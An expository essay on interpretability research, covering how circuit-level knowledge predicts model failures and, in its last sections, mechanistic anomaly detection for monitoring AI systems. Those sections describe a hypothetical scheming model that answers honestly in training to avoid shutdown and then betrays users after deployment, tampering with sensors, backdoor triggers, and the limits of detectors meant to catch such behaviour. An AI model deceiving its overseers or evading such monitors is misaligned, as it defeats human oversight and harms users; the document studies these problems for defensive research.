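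The associative algorithm combines neighboring shuffles. Each position holds the combined effect of the last two shuffles after one layer, the last four after two layers, and the last eight after three. This works because grouping doesn't affect the result. Applying the combination of the first two shuffles and then the combination of the next two has the same effect as applying all four in turn.

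The parity-associative algorithm first rules out half of the possible orders. Every order is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps of two objects to reach it. With three objects, ABC, BCA and CAB are even, and ACB, BAC and CBA are odd. The model only has to count the odd shuffles in the sequence to determine which group the final order belongs to. It then picks one order from that group with a second procedure that resembles the associative algorithm.

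Li, Guo and Andreas told the two algorithms apart by patching activations and by training classifiers to read the order and its parity from each layer. In parity-associative models, the parity was readable from early layers, and some early heads attended mainly to odd shuffles. Associative models had no such heads, and a linear classifier could read the parity only from their final layer or not at all. The researchers caution that a model must show these patterns if it runs the corresponding algorithm, but that showing them doesn't prove it does.

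Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the training length and much less accurate beyond it. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did. In associative models, accuracy first fell below 98% at the same length for the full order and for its parity, while in parity-associative models it fell below 98% at a shorter length for the full order than for the parity.

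As with column addition and counting up, the algorithm affects what kind of mistake to expect. Suppose a parity-associative model has started to fail on a long sequence of shuffles of three objects, and the correct order is ABC. If the model still computes parity reliably, its wrong answers should mostly be BCA or CAB, which have the same parity as ABC. An associative model's mistakes should not favor those two orders.

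The algorithm doesn't predict where the failures begin. Each additional layer should double the number of shuffles that the associative algorithm can combine. The study's main model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers, so in principle it could combine 4,096 shuffles, but its accuracy drops soon after 100. Li, Guo and Andreas found signs that the second procedure in the parity-associative models is brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorized cases. If so, the network poorly carries out a step that is correct in the abstract, and a description of the algorithm alone would not reveal this.

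The task doesn't determine which algorithm a model learns. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended toward the associative algorithm if they had already learned from ordinary text, and toward the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. In some cases, changing only the order of the training examples changed the algorithm. Models that end up with the parity-associative algorithm learn to get the parity right over whole sequences before they learn the full order, whereas associative models learn both together. Researchers may therefore be able to tell which algorithm a model is learning from its early mistakes, without looking inside it. Finding the length at which it fails still requires testing it on longer sequences or examining the parts that combine the shuffles.

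## What does knowing the parts predict that the algorithm does not?

Networks that use the associative algorithm to track shuffled objects start to fail soon after 100 shuffles, although the algorithm could in principle handle thousands. To explain this failure, we have to look at the parts that carry out the algorithm. Herbert Simon made the general point in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). In ordinary use, a bridge behaves like a level piece of road, and drivers can predict that they will get across without knowing anything about steel or concrete. The materials matter when traffic overloads the bridge. A system that works well does what its task requires, so watching it mostly teaches us about the task, but under strain its behavior also depends on its materials.

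The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar distinction in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess-playing computer as his example. Someone who knows the program can predict the next move by assuming that every component works as designed, which Dennett calls the design stance. Someone taking the physical stance would instead calculate the move from the state of the hardware and the laws of physics. That is far too laborious for a working computer, so people mostly take the physical stance when something breaks. If a chip overheats, for example, they can't predict from the program what the computer will do.

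Some failures come from the algorithm alone. The pupil who lines up 4.75 and 3.8 at their last digits gets a wrong answer because of her algorithm, and she would get the same answer on an abacus. Knowing the parts should help predict the other failures, in which a network abandons a correct algorithm or carries it out badly.

### Crab circuits under heat

Researchers can test Simon's argument on animals, because the same nerve circuit has somewhat different parts in each individual. In the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons fires repeatedly in a fixed order to move the muscles that filter food. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of their connections. Versions with very different settings often produced nearly the same rhythm, much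 as structurally different circuits in a language model can do the same job.

If Simon is right, such circuits should behave differently under strain. Lamont Tang, Marder and co-workers (2012) changed the temperature of circuits taken from crabs. Between about 7 and 23°C, the neurons kept nearly the same relative timing in every animal. Above that range, the timing varied more from one animal to the next, and some circuits lost their rhythm until the researchers cooled them again.

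Tang and co-workers took this as a sign that heat exposes individual differences in the circuits. That is plausible, but they inferred the differences from the rhythms and did not predict each animal's failure from measurements of its parts. The result supports only the prediction that circuits with different parts will probably fail in different ways. To predict how a particular circuit will fail, someone would need to know what heat does to each of its components.

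### How a language model decides that a line is full

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, made a more specific prediction from a network's parts. They studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it continued text with a maximum line length. The model has to determine whether the next word still fits, but its input is a list of tokens without their character counts. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

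In one of their prompts, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters including the space, so the model should start a new line. The shorter word "tin" would fit. Gurnee and colleagues found these steps:

1. Count the characters in the current line by adding up the lengths of its tokens, and measure the previous lines in a similar way.
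2. Compare the count with the line width to estimate how much room is left.
3. Break the line if the next word is longer than that.

To confirm the first step, they replaced the activations encoding a count of 42 with the average activations for other counts, and the probability of a line break changed accordingly.

The parts are more complicated than the steps. Ten features represent the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Attention heads in the first two layers together estimate the count. Each head starts from the last line break, counts about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. In the second step, several "boundary heads" attend to the last line break when the count is slightly below the line width. A single boundary head can respond almost identically with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model combines heads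 that respond most strongly at different distances.

These details let us predict two kinds of error that the three steps do not imply and that a perfect counter would not make. If someone disabled all but one boundary head, the model should confuse particular distances from the end of the line. The model should also count less precisely on long lines, because the features for higher counts cover wider ranges.

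### Two characters that disturb the count

Gurnee and colleagues looked for inputs that would mislead the model by examining what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the characters "@@". In a git diff, which records changes to a file, "@@" marks the beginning of a changed passage, where it can make sense to restart the count.

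The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The counting heads attended to both "@@" and the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. The three steps give no reason to expect this, because "@@" adds two to a character count, like any other pair of characters.

As a check, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Before any insertion, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately but left the line break as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of these looked like code or separators. Many of the pairs that lowered it most also changed the heads' attention considerably. Inserting characters also affected the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly which of two texts was shorter.

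The prediction came from the parts, but one could also describe it as a correction to the algorithm. If the first step says "count from the last marker that starts a passage" instead of "count from the last line break", the model's mistake follows from the steps. Nobody would have thought of this revision without seeing what the same heads do in git diffs. The episode also differs from Dennett's examples of breakdown because the heads are not faulty, but do a second job in a setting where it causes an error. A description of the line-breaking algorithm covers only one task, so it leaves out that second job.

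Attention does not fully explain the effect, since most pairs had some influence and distracted heads are only correlated with lost line breaks. Someone who knew nothing about the heads could also have found the harmful pairs by trying all 180, which takes little compute for two-character strings. Inspecting the parts becomes more useful as the number of possible inputs grows, because it narrows down which ones to try.

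### Copying rare words

A model's parts can work less reliably on some inputs than on others. The Pythia models copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, a rule that doesn't depend on how common the token is. Yet Jingcheng Niu and co-workers reported in 2025 that these models copy rare tokens less accurately than common ones.

A likely reason is that the heads have to match vectors, and training has adjusted the vectors of rare words less often. If so, one could predict the weakness from how the heads find the earlier occurrence, but not from the rule alone. The weakness also depends on the model's size, since the four larger Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested still copied rare words with high accuracy. Anyone who suspects the problem can also find it without looking inside the model, by sorting the test words by frequency and comparing the scores.

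### Circuit stability

The examples so far needed a detailed account of one mechanism. Several researchers have instead looked for a single number that measures how much a model uses the same parts on different inputs, hoping it would predict success. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, argues that such a number should predict success. A model that learned a separate procedure for every input length would run out of capacity at some length and fail on longer inputs, whereas a model that reuses one procedure has no such limit.

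To measure reuse, Sun divides a task into subtasks and extracts a "soft circuit" for each. An ordinary circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out, whereas a soft circuit gives every connection a score for its importance. For a connection *e*, the score is

*c*(*e*) = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(model)],

where *L* measures performance against the correct answer and the average runs over the examples of the subtask.

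Sun then compares the rankings of the connections in two soft circuits by Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* connections whose ranks differ by *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, this is

*K* = 1 − 6(*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²) / (*n*³ − *n*).

Suppose five connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one subtask and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. The squared differences add up to 4, so *K* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. *K* ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

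Two soft circuits are equivalent at a threshold α if *K* is at least α. A model is circuit-stable at a level ε if the average *K* between randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε for every way of dividing the task under consideration. Common subtasks count for more in this average than rare ones.

Both definitions concern only parts. Sun acknowledges that two soft circuits can differ even when they implement the same procedure, and defends this with Occam's razor. A model that stores one procedure twice needs a longer description, and in learning theory longer descriptions come with weaker guarantees about performance on new data. That is a reason to prefer a model without duplicates, but it doesn't show that a model with duplicates will make mistakes. Sun suggests that methods from causal abstraction could replace *K* for comparing algorithms.

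### Addition in Gemma-2-2b

Sun's first case study covers addition in Gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters and more than 79,000 connections between components. Each number has one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks, such as adding a two-digit number to an eight-digit one. At a threshold of 0.6, the circuits form roughly five groups:

- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
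- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The groups depend on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks belong to one group. About 80% of the eventual groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so 0.6 is near the start of a rapid increase in the number of groups. Sun also plotted the circuits using a method that needs no threshold, and the same groups were again separate.

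Accuracy also differed between the groups. Swapping the two numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, even though the sum stayed the same. Accuracy was usually higher when the longer number came first. It also dropped steeply between some neighboring subtasks in different groups, such as from six-digit plus six-digit addition to six-digit plus seven-digit addition. Within a group, it declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

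Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition. The accuracy figures support this directly, but the circuits are weaker evidence, because a model could add correctly in both orders while using different parts for each. Column addition takes the same steps for 12 + 12,345,678 and 12,345,678 + 12, but the digits to be added together are at different positions in the prompt, so different attention heads may have to fetch them.

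Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) went further in an earlier analysis of the same model, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*. They claim that Gemma-2-2b changes its algorithm between three classes of addition problem: those with numbers of equal length, those with at least one single-digit number, and all others. They measured the importance of each attention head by activation patching on 1,000 pairs of problems per class. The important heads lay mostly in layers 14 to 17 for numbers of equal length and in early and late layers for problems with a single-digit number. For the remaining problems, they were scattered across the network.

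These are differences between parts, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they treat changes in structure as changes in algorithm without having identified the algorithms. They also patched only attention heads, because they thought MLPs mainly retrieve facts. Nikankin and colleagues later found that MLPs produce the answers in the arithmetic models they examined, so the patching may have missed the most informative components. Sun and colleagues chose the three classes after seeing where accuracy changed sharply, not from the circuits, so here behavior predicted the circuits.

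### When using different parts is right

The second case study shows why a high stability score is not always good. Sun tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions made of "True", "False", "not", "and" and "or". If an expression contains only "not" and either "True" or "False", adding parentheses doesn't change its meaning, so "not (not True)" is equivalent to "not not True". Phi-1.5 nevertheless used significantly different circuits for the two forms. Adding parentheses lowered its performance by 40% and tended to reverse its answer.

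Parentheses do matter when an expression contains "and". "(not False) and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. A good model might therefore need different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses, and phi-1.5 did use different ones. This time its performance hardly changed. The result was similar when Sun added "or".

Each of the three cases showed much the same significant difference between circuits, but the difference accompanied failure in one case and success in the others. To interpret it, Sun had to know beforehand which expressions a model should treat alike. That knowledge comes from the task, at Marr's computational level, not from the circuits.

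In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b judged whether sentences about sports were plausible. For example, "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is implausible because Cazorla plays soccer. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. Since the task has no obvious subtasks, Sun divided the examples at random into five groups. Random groups contain the same kinds of sentence, so the stability score mainly reflects how much the extracted circuit varies from sample to sample, as Sun concedes. Step-by-step reasoning may have made the circuits either more consistent or easier to measure.

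None of the case studies compares predictions from stability with predictions from behavior alone. This comparison matters because computing a soft circuit requires examples with correct answers from every subtask, and anyone who has those examples can measure accuracy directly. Stability would be useful if it predicted accuracy on a subtask for which the researcher had no answers, such as nine-digit addition, better than the trend in accuracy from one to eight digits does.

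### Predicting how image models cope with new kinds of picture

Researchers who work on image models have made such comparisons, but they disagree about whether to study circuits. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that reverse-engineering circuits often fails to yield warning signs of problems in deployment, and it recommends measuring properties of the whole network instead. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, favor circuits. They consider confidence and similar measures unreliable because these draw only on a model's outputs.

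*Inside-Out* addresses two problems. The first is choosing the best of several models, before deployment, for images that have no labels. The second is noticing, after deployment, when the chosen model is getting worse. For the second problem, the paper proposes the circuit shift score, which measures the distance between a model's circuit on familiar images and its circuit on new ones. It defines several versions of this distance. One counts how many of the strongest connections the two circuits share, and another compares the rankings of all connections, as Sun does.

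The score tracks parts, so, like Sun's measure, it doesn't show whether the algorithm has changed. It also has to be calibrated to determine how much change is too much, and for this Peng and colleagues used artificially altered images, for example with fog or noise added or made to look like cartoons. Three of the five kinds of corruption in their ImageNet tests (snow, frost and defocus blur) also occur in the calibration set, which may have made those tests easier.

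Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, propose a rival called the circuit alignment score, which needs only images from the training domains. PACS, their main benchmark, contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of thing. The researchers extract one circuit per class in each style. The dog circuit for photos should resemble the dog circuit for cartoons and differ from the horse circuit for cartoons. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class *i* in one style and the circuit for class *j* in another, then

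score = (average of *S*ᵢⱼ where *i* = *j*) − (average of *S*ᵢⱼ where *i* ≠ *j*).

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.7 for matching classes and 0.3 and 0.2 for different ones, the score is the difference between the averages, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. This score again compares parts, but it also depends on whether the model separates its classes.

Banerjee and colleagues computed the score for 48 image models that differed in architecture and training, and compared it with many other predictors. The table shows how some of these predictors rank-correlate with accuracy on a kind of image the models had not seen. The last row shows the result for a method that estimates accuracy from a model's confidence on the new images.

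| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit shift score, vision transformers only | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Circuit alignment score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on familiar images | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Confidence (ATC) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Both circuit scores rank better than the two behavioral methods on all three benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence so far that knowing whether the parts are the same provides information that ordinary testing does not, although neither comparison is quite fair.

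Banerjee and colleagues note that the circuit shift score had the advantage of calibration data covering unfamiliar images. They also place its result in the setting after deployment, where a score must rank different kinds of image for one model. The other rows rank models. On PACS, Peng and colleagues made nine sets of new images by splitting paintings, cartoons and photos into three random subsets each, so a score can rank the sets almost perfectly by getting the three styles in the right order.

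Ranking is also easier than estimating the accuracy itself. On DomainNet, estimates from the circuit shift score were off by 9.97 percentage points on average, compared with 5.27 for estimates from accuracy on familiar images. On Office-Home, the errors were 5.34 and 4.85 points. The circuit shift score was more accurate only on PACS, where it was off by 2.09 points, compared with 4.96.

The circuit alignment score also did better than accuracy on familiar images by this measure, with average errors of 2.14 to 4.08 points. But it uses differences between the training styles, and the behavioral method in the table apparently doesn't. Those differences matter to the score, whose rank correlation was only about 0.39 to 0.52 with a single training style. A fairer comparison would be with a behavioral method that trains a model on photos and paintings, tests it on cartoons, and uses that accuracy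 to predict how well the same kind of model does on sketches.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their ranking of models converges to the true ranking as the number of styles grows. The proof assumes the relation in question, that a model with higher accuracy on new styles always has a higher circuit alignment score. They support this assumption with the correlations in the table.

How well accuracy predicts depends on the models being compared. In *Inside-Out*, the rank correlation between models' accuracy on a familiar style and their accuracy on a new one averages about 0.88 across the 12 pairs of styles in PACS, much higher than the 0.73 that Banerjee and colleagues found. A second circuit score, one version of the measure that Peng and colleagues designed for choosing between models, averages about 0.90 and predicts better than accuracy in 10 of the 12 pairs. The difference may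 be small partly because their models vary so much, from 48% accuracy on familiar images for those with untrained starting points to 97% for pretrained ones. Almost any sensible measure can tell such models apart.

### Keeping only the stable parts

Different samples of images can yield different circuits for the same model. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the components that survive such changes. They take any existing method for finding circuits and run it on 1,000 random selections of images from one class, each of which leaves out about 60% of the images. They keep a component only if it belongs to the circuit in more than 95% of the selections.

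If *p* is the share of images left out and τ the required share of selections, the decision to retain a component provably stays the same when someone adds, removes or replaces up to

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*

images, rounded down. With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change of one image. Larger collections of images allow stronger guarantees, up to 59 changes in the experiments. The guarantee concerns which parts belong to the circuit and says nothing about the model's answers or its algorithm.

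Anani and colleagues found the circuits using ordinary ImageNet photos, then tested them on new kinds of images by running the model with everything outside the circuit switched off. The table shows how often ResNet-101, an image classifier, named the right class.

| Images | Whole model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
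| OOD-CV (unusual conditions) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photos that classifiers get wrong) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits are also smaller than the ordinary ones, by 52% on ImageNet and by 15% to 41% on the new images. But the scores are easy to misread because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. Switching off the parts that support other classes makes the right answer more likely, even if the circuit has become no better at distinguishing crocodiles from lizards.

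The figures therefore can't predict what the whole model will do. Someone who relied on the circuit's 94% for ImageNet-A would expect the model to succeed, but it fails 93% of the time. The isolated IOI circuit had the same flaw when it outperformed GPT-2 small on prompts that mention Mary three times. Anani and colleagues found a milder case in GPT-2 small on a harder version of the IOI task, where the certified circuit was right on 91% of unfamiliar prompts and the whole model on 79%. Their baseline is always an ordinary circuit, so the results don't show whether certification predicts failures better than confidence or accuracy would.

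They also searched for circuits again on the new images. The certified circuits overlapped more with their original versions than the ordinary circuits did, and ImageNet-A showed one of the largest improvements in overlap. The whole model gets nearly all of the ImageNet-A photos wrong, so a more stable set of parts does not mean that it will answer correctly.

The discarded parts may be more useful for prediction than the retained ones. In the ordinary circuit for digital watches, the components that certification dropped responded mostly to hands and wrists, while the remaining ones responded to watch faces and dials. Hands and wrists often appear in photos of watches, and the whole model still contains the components that respond to them, so one could test whether it mistakes a bare wrist for a watch. Gurnee and colleagues similarly tried "@@" after seeing which heads attend to it, and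 their guess about Claude 3.5 Haiku was right. The guess about the image model would still need to be checked against the model's answers.

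## Can a change of mechanism be detected while the output still looks normal?

Checking a label against the photo or a sum with a calculator doesn't help when a model gives a normal-looking answer for a bad reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag these answers by using the model's internals to detect unusual mechanisms. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that this resembles mechanistic interpretability but doesn't require people to understand the mechanism.

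### The diamond in the vault

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner could choose a security plan for which the model predicts that the cameras will still show the diamond. But the predicted pictures would look the same if a robber had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the cameras.

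ARC's plan starts with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers explain why the model predicts a diamond in these situations. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. They then test whether that explanation applies to each new input. The explanation fails if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, because the atoms did not stay in place. The picture is unchanged only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

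Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas ARC is looking for unusual processing, which can occur on an ordinary input and be absent on a strange one. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that describes the model's behavior on input *x*, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input *x*\*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] the normal reasons account for.

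A messy network may have many reasons for predicting a diamond. Suppose there are *N* separate ones, which occur with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_N on the trusted set. A few trusted cases might involve tampering after all, so let ε be an upper limit on their share. ARC calls a set *S* of reasons plausibly good if

(sum of *p*ₖ for the reasons *k* in *S*) ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N).

The detector flags a new input if some plausibly good set fails to explain it. Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. Every plausibly good set must contain the first two reasons but can omit the third. The detector therefore flags any input that depends on the third reason, whether that reason is tampering or something rare but harmless.

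The procedure presupposes a formal definition of an explanation, and ARC did not have an adequate one.

### What "reason" refers to

ARC hopes to use the same method on a model that answers honestly during training only because it expects dishonest answers to threaten its survival. After deployment, the model starts giving false answers that serve its own goal. ARC hopes to distinguish the two behaviors even though they "involve the same parts of the model", so a reason in ARC's sense is not a set of parts.

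A reason is closer to an algorithm, since the model's answers depend on different intermediate quantities: its beliefs about the world in training, and its calculations of which lie would be most useful in deployment. But a reason isn't quite an algorithm. A model that simulates physics could take the same steps for a real diamond and a fake, tracking atoms and computing how light reflects off them, with only the values differing. ARC looks for explanations in terms of both the weights and the properties of the inputs, so one algorithm can produce the same output for two different reasons.

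ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. For example, with *n* = 5 and *a* = 2, 2⁵ is 32, which leaves 2 when divided by 5. Most other numbers fail. With *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves 8 when divided by 15. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

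A number *n* with no repeated prime factor passes the test for every *a* if *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The Carmichael number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it only because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test follows the same procedure for primes and Carmichael numbers and gives the same result, but for different mathematical reasons. A detector that compared only the steps or the parts would not flag 561.

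### Can mechanisms always be told apart?

ARC uses this example to ask whether there is always an efficient way to distinguish two mechanisms. A search for a large number that passes the Fermat test and has a property rare among primes may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that produce good camera pictures may return a plan to tamper with the cameras.

Other tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but there is no obvious way to automatically derive them from the Fermat test. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had an efficient test without such exceptions. A training procedure might likewise find a mechanism that responds to both real diamonds and tampering without finding one that tells them apart.

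ARC knew of no clear case where two distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no known efficient test can tell them apart. This is only weak evidence that efficient tests always exist, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to look for counterexamples. The author gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim is false, some pairs of mechanisms can't be efficiently told apart, even with better interpretability.

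### Harmless novelty and familiar motives

Even a detector that flagged every new reason for a normal-looking output would not separate good reasons from bad ones. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted situations, but later a robber breaks in and the AI system stops him. The diamond is still on camera, but for a new reason, so the detector may flag the successful defense just as it would flag tampering.

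ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its being there is a common cause of both readings, however it came to be safe. If someone has faked the readings, a safe diamond is not their common cause.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discusses a related proposal to leave out half of the steps in an AI system's plan and check whether the camera pictures still match. If the plan is to tamper with the cameras, the pictures may contradict each other, with one showing the diamond and another an empty vault. If the plan is an honest defense, the robber may succeed, but all the cameras will show that the diamond is gone. The proposal has trouble when the robber also attacks the cameras, because half of an honest defense then protects only some of them, and the pictures contradict each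 other even though the AI system has done nothing wrong.

Matolcsi also expects harmless novelty to cause many false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. His colleagues thought only more outlandish changes would cause them. Neither side could test its view because no algorithm existed.

Matolcsi also worries about the opposite error, in which the detector misses a betrayal. A scheming model might behave well in training because that helps it gain power in the long run, and later betray its users for the same reason. The betrayal is an anomaly if we describe the model's original reason as "answer honestly to avoid being shut down", but not if we describe it as "do whatever increases power". The detector would need to describe reasons at a level of detail where the betrayal counts as new but a different drill does not, and he doubts that such a level exists.

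### Alice, Bob and unusual activations

Researchers lack a definition of a reason, so they have mostly looked for unusual activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors of such activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from a "Bob-like" group. On addition questions, for instance, the faulty rule might be to increase the first digit of every sum by one, which gives 36 for 12 + 14.

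The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with twelve other names from each group. The detectors therefore had to flag Bob's way of answering without having seen it, and without flagging inputs just because the questions were harder or the names were new.

One simple detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector *x* is from the trusted average μ:

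*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

The matrix Σ records how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. Suppose two independent activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A shift of 3 in the first gives a distance of 3, while the same shift in the second gives only 0.3, because the second activation often varies that much.

A second method, the local outlier factor, checks whether an activation vector is farther from its nearest trusted vectors than those vectors are from their own neighbors. Researchers can also apply it to estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer. A third method counts features that never occurred in the trusted set. The quantum entropy score has an advantage over these methods because it also uses the unlabeled test data to find directions in which those data vary unusually, but this requires collecting many possible anomalies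 first.

The table gives the average AUROC for telling Bob prompts from Alice prompts, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy (uses test data) | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor on effects of heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Features absent from the trusted set | – | 0.74 |

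Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and on those questions the output looks normal. The quantum entropy score for Mistral still reached 0.93 on them, compared with 0.96 where Alice and Bob disagree. The local outlier factor on activations reached 0.84 and 0.81, respectively. The detectors don't depend on the answer being wrong.

But the detectors may be detecting the names instead of the faulty rule. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob". When Johnston and colleagues used more names, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition. Even with more names, the model still has to distinguish the two groups, and a detector could pick up on that distinction alone. Mistral's results on modular addition suggest that this happens, since the detectors averaged 0.88 even though the model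 had barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

### Where the detectors failed

The detectors did best on the five arithmetic datasets, where their average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 across the two models. They did much worse on the other tasks, especially for Llama.

| Task | Mistral | Llama | Had Llama learned Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
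| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |

In three of the cases where detectors scored low on Llama, the model did not behave differently for Bob, so those scores are not failures of detection. The clearest failure is on sentiment, where Llama had learned the rule but the average detector scored close to chance and the best reached only 0.74. For city populations, Alice's correct answers were always "true" in the easy questions and never in the hard ones. This shift may have hidden Bob's effect in Llama, though the detectors did well on Mistral despite it.

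EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose work, published two progress reports on these experiments. In the first report, the results on Mistral were moderately encouraging, though high accuracy sometimes depended on settings that may be hard to tune. For the second, the team ran the detectors on Llama, which it had held back as a check. The team concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

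The distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to their overall spread, predicted detection well. This relative distance was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. More sophisticated statistics on the same activations may therefore not help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor's scores on Mistral, and 0.99 with the feature count's scores on Llama. Their correlation with the scores of the detector based on the effects of heads was only 0.60, but simply combining these effects with activations did not improve the results.

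### Changing the weights slightly

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and check whether its loss (a measure of how badly it does) on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted inputs. If the model relies on the same weights for two inputs, its losses on them should change in similar ways. This method avoids comparing activations.

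The method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small random steps, with one pull toward weights that work well on trusted data and another back toward the starting point.
2. After each step, record the loss on every trusted input and every new input. The loss is relative to the model's original answer, so nobody has to know the correct one.
3. Compute the correlation between the losses on the new input and those on each trusted input.
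4. Average these correlations and flag the new input if the average is low.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five changes to the weights produce these losses.

| Input | Losses after each change | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 | 1 |
| New, processed normally | 2, 3, 2, 4, 4 | 0.95 |
| New, processed abnormally | 4, 1, 3, 4, 3 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern on a photo, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. ARC had recommended backdoors as a test because researchers know which inputs activate the second mechanism.

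The theory behind the method also concerns weights. Let *g* and *g*′ be the gradients of the loss on two inputs, which describe how each loss responds to a small change in each weight. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the random steps, the covariance of the two losses is approximately *g*ᵀ *C* *g*′. This is zero if the two inputs depend on separate directions in which the weights can change. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must use directions that barely affect normal answers, because otherwise it would lower the model's accuracy and someone would notice.

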